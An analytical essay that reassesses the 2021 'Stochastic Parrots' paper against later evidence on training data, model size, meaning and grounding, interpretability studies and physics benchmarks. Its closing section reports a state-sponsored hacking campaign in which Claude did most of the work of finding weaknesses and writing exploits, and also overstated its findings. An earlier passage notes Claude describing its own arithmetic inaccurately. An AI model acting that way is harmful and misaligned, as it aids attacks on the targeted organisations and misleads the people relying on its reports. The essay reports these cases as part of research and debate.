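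"Stochastic Parrots" recommended curating and documenting datasets instead of ingesting everything on the web. Leading developers now train on tens of trillions of tokens and disclose less about their data than OpenAI did in 2020, when it published the size and main sources of GPT-3's training text. Stanford HAI finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose dataset sizes for several of their most resource-intensive models. Of the 95 notable models in its 2025 data, 80 were released without their training code.

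However, secrecy is a different problem from the one in the 2021 paper, because a company may have detailed internal records that it refuses to publish. Developers can also document a modern dataset despite its size. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, publishes the training data for its Olmo models and explains how it selected and filtered the text. Outsiders can search that data even though nobody could read all of it.

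The European Union's AI Act now requires limited disclosure of training data. Companies that have released general-purpose models since August 2025 must publish a summary of the training content, and companies with older models have until August 2027 to do so. Under the official template, the summary lists the main datasets and, for text collected from the web, the most heavily used sites. Companies must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The European Commission can fine violators from August 2026. These rules are much weaker than what Bender and colleagues proposed, because a company can collect as much data as it likes and summarise it afterwards.

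### Memorised text and copyright

The 2021 paper discusses memorised training data only as a threat to privacy. It cites an experiment in which researchers extracted personal information from a language model and found that larger models were easier to attack. Bender and colleagues add that the risk is little less if the information was already public, since the model gives people another way to find it.

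"Stochastic Parrots" does not discuss copyright, although it mentions that GPT-3's training data included a collection of books. Copyright later became one of the main disputes about training data. In December 2023 the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft, and the complaint included long passages of *Times* articles that GPT-4 had reproduced almost word for word. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic's use of books to train its models was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion. Some publishers now sell access to their content, including the *Times*, which signed a licensing deal with Amazon in May 2025.

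"Stochastic Parrots" recognized that large models can repeat their training text, which is the technical fact behind part of these lawsuits. But it did not address who owns that text, and disputes over ownership have cost AI companies far more money than the privacy problem it described.

### Does size matter?

In January 2021, Goldberg objected that the paper's title asks whether language models can be too big, yet "not a single criticism or concern in the paper is actually about model size". A small model can waste energy, learn from bad data and repeat slurs. He feared people would conclude that small models were safe.

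He was right about energy, and he gave a good example. Google's Switch model had about nine times as many parameters as GPT-3 but used only a small fraction of them for each token. Patterson and colleagues later calculated that training Switch took 179 megawatt-hours, compared with 1,287 for GPT-3.

According to Goldberg, Gebru replied on social media that "size" included the size of the training data. The paper supports her, since its first sentence describes model size in terms of both parameters and training data. Goldberg answered that the argument still failed because Bender and colleagues had shown only that a large dataset isn't enough to guarantee diversity or quality, not that a dataset can be too large.

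In this answer, he overlooks documentation debt, the argument that a dataset is too large if its makers lack the resources to document it. He also overlooks memorisation, which "Stochastic Parrots" explicitly says is worse in larger models. As one reader of his essay pointed out, the biggest models are also harder to study because running them takes so much hardware.

Later evidence makes parameter counts look even less useful as a measure of cost. Developers' reported counts have stayed near a trillion for three years, partly because the leading companies stopped reporting them, while the computing used in training has kept rising. Selecting data carefully can also make up for some of the difference in size. Olmo 3.1 Think has 32 billion parameters, and Grok 4 has nearly 90 times as many. Stanford HAI calls their results comparable on several tests, including a 2025 high-school mathematics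 competition, but its chart gives 78.1% for Olmo 3 and 92.7% for Grok 4, which means the smaller model got about three times as many questions wrong. The smaller model's score is still impressive and supports the 2021 paper's advice to put more effort into curating data, although even this model is almost a hundred times as large as BERT.

### Barriers to entry

Bender and colleagues wrote in 2021 that high costs "erect barriers to entry", so that fewer people can take part in the research and fewer languages gain from it. Strubell and colleagues had made much the same point in 2019, when they warned of a "rich get richer" cycle in research funding and proposed a publicly funded computing service for universities. The June 2026 article that declared every warning true credits the 2021 paper with a broader prediction, that a few companies would gain power over language and culture.

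The narrower prediction came true. In 2019 Strubell's team estimated that training GPT-2 cost between $13,000 and $43,000 in rented computing. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million, more than 10,000 times as much. Industry produced 87 of the 95 notable models in Stanford HAI's data for 2025, and universities produced one on their own.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the main evidence against the broader claim. They let a university or a small company use and adapt a model without paying to train it. Unrestricted open weights were the second most common form of release in 2025, after paid access through a developer's servers. Google and Meta now account for a fairly small share of downloads on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. But someone who downloads a model still inherits the developer's choices about training data. Power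 over culture is also much harder to measure than spending. Research by the firm Graphite, cited by Stanford HAI, found that AI generated just over half of new online articles by early 2025. If that is roughly right, the companies that train the models have a lot of influence over what people read, but the finding doesn't show whether they have changed what people think.

### The advice to stop

Bender and colleagues predicted the downsides of larger models fairly well, but the industry ignored their advice to back off from building ever larger ones. Five technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, and the IEA expects that to rise by 75% in 2026. Companies did become more efficient, as the paper had urged, but they had financial reasons to do so and used the savings to run more AI.

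Whether they should have stopped depends on the benefits as well as the drawbacks, and the 2021 paper discusses the benefits only briefly. It considers one use of large models that serves a marginalised group, automatic captions for deaf people, and suggests that other methods could improve the captions. In its remarks about Dhivehi and Sudanese Arabic, it also assumes that speakers of smaller languages gain little from large models.

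GShard, which Patterson's 2021 paper cites in direct reply, is a counterexample to the idea that scale serves only speakers of dominant languages. It is a Google translation model with 600 billion parameters that covers 100 languages, still a small share of the thousands that people speak. Larger versions translated better, and the gains were greatest for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba. Training it emitted 4.3 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent after counting Google's purchases of clean power. Bender and colleagues had listed GShard in their table of large models but mentioned only its size.

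## Whether "stochastic parrot" describes what language models do

Bender and colleagues (2021) call a language model a "stochastic parrot", which they define as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how probably they combine, "without any reference to meaning". They give little argument for this description and rely on one from Bender and Koller's 2020 paper *Climbing towards NLU*, usually known as the octopus paper.

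### The octopus

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at spotting patterns, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. It then starts answering in B's place. This works until A writes that a bear is attacking and asks what to do with some sticks. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick, so it can't help. Weil (2023), in *You Are Not a Parrot*, a magazine profile of Bender, calls the story "a fable for our time".

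The argument behind it has four steps:

1. A language model learns only from form, meaning the words as written.
2. Meaning links form to something outside language.
3. Nobody can work out that link from form alone.
4. So a language model doesn't learn meaning, and its output carries none.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation, M ⊆ E × I, between expressions (E) and communicative intents (I), which are the things people want to get across. In their account, understanding an expression means finding the intent that goes with it. Training text contains billions of expressions but no intents, so they conclude that a system trained on it has "a priori no way to learn meaning".

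### What models are trained on

GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model in 2021, learned only by predicting text, so the first step was correct for it. Gyges says in *Polly Wants a Better Argument* that the step is not correct for any major model since 2023.

Developers now train models on images paired with text, which links a word like "coconut" to something outside language. Gyges points out that this was already possible when the paper came out. Researchers had trained programs to caption photographs by 2015, and OpenAI announced CLIP, which learned from pictures and their captions, two months before the FAccT conference.

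Developers also train language models on human feedback. People compare several answers to the same question, and developers train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, then adjust the language model to score well with it. This is a fairly weak link to the world, because people can prefer a wrong answer that sounds good. Checking answers automatically provides a stronger link. For example, a model writes a program, software runs it against a set of tests, and training reinforces whatever led to a pass, so code that looks right but crashes is not rewarded.

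Bender and Koller had allowed for something like this, writing that a learner given Java code together with its tests would have "partial grounding" and could conceivably learn what Java means. Gyges concludes that, by Bender and Koller's own standard, today's models have access to meaning. That goes a bit far, since a test suite shows what a line of Java does but not what "heartbreak" means. But it is now hard to argue that the models learn only from form.

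One possible defence relies on how Bender and colleagues define a language model, as a system trained to predict strings of text. They add in a footnote that placing one inside a larger system that steers its output doesn't give it communicative intent, and propose asking whether the system, or the organisation running it, is accountable for the truth of the output. Mitchell made a similar distinction in her 2026 essay, writing that AI systems, as opposed to language models, are not stochastic parrots. This defence preserves the argument as it applies to GPT-3, but leaves it with little bearing on the products that led people to call the paper prophetic.

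### What meaning is

Christopher Manning, a computational linguist at Stanford, rejects the second step. He told Weil that tying meaning to things in the world is a "narrow position", and he prefers to say that a word's meaning is a description of the contexts in which it appears. On that view, language models do learn meaning. When Weil asked him to define meaning, though, he said, "Honestly, I think that's difficult." Manning is a partner in a fund that invests in AI, but the idea predates the fund. The linguist J. R. Firth popularized a version of it in the 1950s.

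Gyges adds that people learn many concepts, such as group theory and habeas corpus, mostly through words. A lawyer interpreting a statute relates its sentences to other texts.

Gyges also calls the octopus argument circular because it defines meaning as something outside language, so a model trained only on language fails to learn meaning whatever it does. But that conclusion doesn't follow from the definition alone. The people who wrote the training text had seen bears and sticks, and what they saw affected which words they put next to each other. Even on Bender and Koller's definition, then, a learner might recover a good deal about the world from the words alone, and it would take experiments to find out whether it can.

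### What text alone can teach

Bender and Koller had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals". It failed, and they argued that the problem was beyond any pure language model. Before they presented their paper at a conference in July 2020, Brown and colleagues had already published the GPT-3 results. After seeing a few examples, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right and 80% of three-digit ones. Brown and colleagues searched its training text for the three-digit problems and found fewer than 1% of them.

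The prediction that a system trained only on text could not help someone fend off a bear has held up no better. Gyges cites an early version of GPT-4 that was reportedly trained only on text. Researchers asked it how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, and it suggested arranging the eggs on the book in a three-by-three grid and laying the laptop on top.

Correct answers don't show how a model arrived at them, though. For *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from 20 million games of the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or that there was a board. About one in 10,000 of its predicted moves was illegal. Li's team then trained small networks, called probes, to read the state of each square from the model's internal activity. The probes were wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared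 with about 26% for probes of an untrained model.

A probe might pick up information that the model never uses. So Li's team altered the model's internal activity to flip a disc in its representation of the board, and the model began predicting moves that were legal in the altered position. It had learned to represent the board from strings of moves and was using that representation to choose the next one. Othello is a very easy case, because the moves completely determine the board, whereas sentences don't completely determine the state of the world.

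In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They broke its activity into features, which are patterns that respond to a recognisable idea, and traced which features affected which others. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced those features with ones for California, it answered "Sacramento". The model also planned ahead when writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", activating features for "rabbit" before it started the second line. When the researchers suppressed those features, it wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

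This is hard to reconcile with "haphazardly". But one of Lindsey's examples supports the parrot view. The model added 36 and 59 using two processes at once, one estimating the rough size of the total and the other working out the last digit. When asked how it had done this, it gave the schoolbook method of carrying the one. That explanation seems to have come from other people's text rather than from the procedure the model used. Anthropic also has an interest in its models looking clever, and Lindsey's team got a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

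Gyges relies most on work by Minyoung Huh and colleagues (2024), who found that models trained only on text and models trained only on images organise things more similarly as they get larger. Huh's team compared which items each model represents as most alike. The similarity grew with size but reached only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Gyges writes as if this settled the matter, although Huh's team left open whether 0.16 is a high score.

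Bender and colleagues stated that no intention to communicate lies behind generated text, and that the program producing it has no model of the world or of what the reader is thinking. The experiments show that the claim about the world is wrong. The reason given in 2021, that the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener", did not support that claim. It is relevant to the claims about intentions and readers, but not to whether a model can represent the state of a game board or the fact that Dallas is in Texas.

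### Down the garden path

In 2021, Bender and colleagues wrote that "no actual language understanding is taking place" when models do language tests, and that careful changes to the test data could show this. They also warned that the field might be wasting research effort, asking whether models that could "cheat" their way through these tests had led researchers "down the garden path".

They had good evidence for that. Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao (2019) had studied a test in which a model reads a claim and a reason, then picks which of two assumptions connects them. BERT scored 77%, three points below untrained people, but it relied on clues such as the word "not", which appeared more often in correct answers. When Niven and Kao added a reversed version of each problem so that the clues no longer helped, BERT did no better than chance.

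Some researchers expected the same from GPT-3. Quanta Magazine interviewed 19 people for a 2025 oral history. One of them, Christopher Potts, who chairs Stanford's linguistics department, recalled preparing logic questions to show his group that GPT-3 was a "party trick", but then having to admit it was much more. Another, Chris Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania, found that with GPT-3 he could probably reproduce in a month what had taken a doctoral student five years.

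Results from 2026 differ much more from Niven and Kao's. *TheoPhysEval* (2026), by Chandra and colleagues, is a set of 50 unpublished, research-level problems in theoretical physics, so a model could not have seen the answers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right. The models were almost as accurate without web search and background papers, which Chandra's team reads as a sign that the models have memorised much of the literature. So there is some parroting here, but a physicist who had memorised the literature would still have to do the calculation.

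The closest test to Niven and Kao's is in *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). In some of its problems, a model must derive a published result. In others, the theoretical conditions are changed so that the published answer no longer applies, and the model must work out what follows. Without tools, the weakest of five models solved 8 of the 43 changed problems and the best solved 32. The best score on published results was 43 out of 63, a slightly lower share. The weakest model performed rather like BERT, unlike the best one. Even with tools, the models made conceptual errors and left out steps of arguments.

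AI agents have led a breakthrough in theoretical computer science, though Chandra's team notes that they have yet to lead one in theoretical physics. In November 2026 a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about when quantum computers can beat ordinary ones. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people the conjecture is named after, reported that the proof had passed the proof checker Lean and that human experts had understood it.

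Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that readers supply the coherence of generated text by imagining an author. The Lean check matters for this argument because it doesn't depend on a reader's interpretation. Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from the ones before, so it would reject text that merely sounded like mathematics.

The warning about research was wrong about where the approach was heading, but it was right about the test scores of 2020 and had a point about what the field might lose. R. Thomas McCoy, a linguist at Yale, told Quanta Magazine that ChatGPT had made entire types of research uninteresting or impractical for academics, and that people who study models without access to the training data are becoming "LLM-ologists" instead of scientists. Anna Rogers, of the IT University of Copenhagen, doesn't think language has been solved. Bender told the magazine she believes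 the shift to chatbots is "a dead end".

### Bender's reply

In a May 2026 essay answering her critics, Bender wrote that "stochastic parrot" describes how language models work and was never a hypothesis that a new result could disprove. She also argued that remixing pieces of text can produce something new, so novel output doesn't count against the phrase. She accepted that models trained on both images and text understand, but only in a thin sense.

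Her point about novelty is fair. The 2021 definition concerns sequences that a model has seen, and those sequences can be short. Most true sentences are new arrangements of old words, and so is most of a new proof. But if remixing can include proving a conjecture that experts had failed to prove, then calling a model a remixer gives no idea of what it can do. Many people who repeat the phrase "stochastic parrot" nevertheless use it as a reason to expect little from language models.

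The claim that the phrase was never a hypothesis is harder to accept. In 2021 Bender and colleagues wrote that experiments "can" show that language models lack understanding, and cited the experiments. The octopus paper predicted that language models would fail at simple arithmetic. Bender said in a November 2024 lecture at Harvey Mudd College that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared asking one to consulting a Magic 8 Ball (*Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, The Student Life).

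That can be tested too. Suppose a toy gave the right answer to each physics problem half the time, which is generous, since the problems are not yes-or-no questions. The probability of at least 49 right out of 50 would be:

(50 + 1) ÷ 2⁵⁰ ≈ 1 in 22 trillion

Perhaps Bender meant that nothing in the system is designed to make its output true, so a correct answer is a lucky by-product of predicting likely words. That was a reasonable description of GPT-3. It fits much less well once developers reward a model for answers that pass a check, though some models still often make things up.

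The remark about thin understanding concedes more than it seems to, because "thin" understanding is different from "no actual" understanding. Bender doesn't say how thick understanding would have to be. The remark also fits poorly with *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026), an encyclopedia article dated that January, in which she writes that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are at a fundamental level "only manipulating linguistic form", though all three products accept pictures.

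### Competence without understanding

Four days after ChatGPT's release, Sam Altman tweeted, "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u." Bender told Weil that people who say this so badly want the models to be intelligent that they will "devalue" themselves to match. In her encyclopedia article, she treats the tweet as an attempt to protect OpenAI's claim to be building artificial intelligence.

She may be right about the motive. The tweet is a weak argument because it offers no evidence that people talk by stringing together likely words. A better argument is that describing a brain as cells passing signals to each other also leaves out meaning, yet nobody concludes that people understand nothing. Similarly, "it only predicts the next word" can be true of a model without settling what the model has to work out to predict well.

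Defenders of the phrase can accept all the results and still deny that they show understanding. In the classic case for this view, made in 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese in a room with a rulebook that tells him which symbols to send out in reply to the symbols that come in. People outside think they are writing to a Chinese speaker, but the man understands none of it. Bender makes a related point in her encyclopedia article, writing that without a theory of how a system gets its good scores, talk of its "reasoning" may only reflect how the testers interpret what they see.

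That is a sensible demand, and work like Lindsey's starts to meet it. The Texas experiment is evidence about how the model got from the question to the answer. It doesn't answer Searle's objection, which he would make to any program, however well people understood its workings. But since no result could count against that objection, it also gives no reason to expect particular failures, such as a model being bad at physics.

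The 2021 paper's argument about communicative intent has held up best. When a person makes a claim, other people can ask what they meant and hold them to it. A chatbot has no reputation or savings to lose, and a company can disown what its chatbot writes, which would be a problem even if every answer were correct.

*In defense of stochastic parrots*, an essay from February 2026, also defends the phrase. It calls the phrase a near-perfect account of how models are built, but concedes that newer training methods improved them in ways its author would not have predicted. It also urges other sceptics to stop denying that the models are useful. The essay argues that chatbots harm students because they are useful, since they spare students the effort through which they learn.

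### Harms from models that work

Gyges makes the same complaint from the other side of the argument, saying that ethicists who insist language models don't work can't prepare anyone for the damage that working models do. The examples are students who have chatbots write their papers and the Chinese government's use of minority-language models for surveillance. The first example is slightly unfair to Bender and colleagues, who did list term papers among the possible misuses.

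Surveillance is a gap in "Stochastic Parrots". Almost every harm it describes comes from text that is biased, abusive, mistranslated or written to deceive, and that readers take too seriously. The main exception is the extraction of personal details from training data. The paper doesn't consider what people might do with a model that correctly answers hard technical questions, and when it mentions people looking for dangerous knowledge, it assumes the answers won't be credible.

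Hacking is the clearest case. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a reporter, "I could hack into any system on the internet, and control it." Bender told Weil that people could take this as a threat from a malicious agent, which she called the "Terminator fantasy version", or notice that the product encouraged them to imagine an agent. She was right about Bing, which had no such ability, but a program can help somebody break into a computer without having ill will or a mind.

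In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, including finding weaknesses and writing the code to exploit them. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes reported login details that didn't work. The attackers had to check its output, but they still got into a few of their targets.
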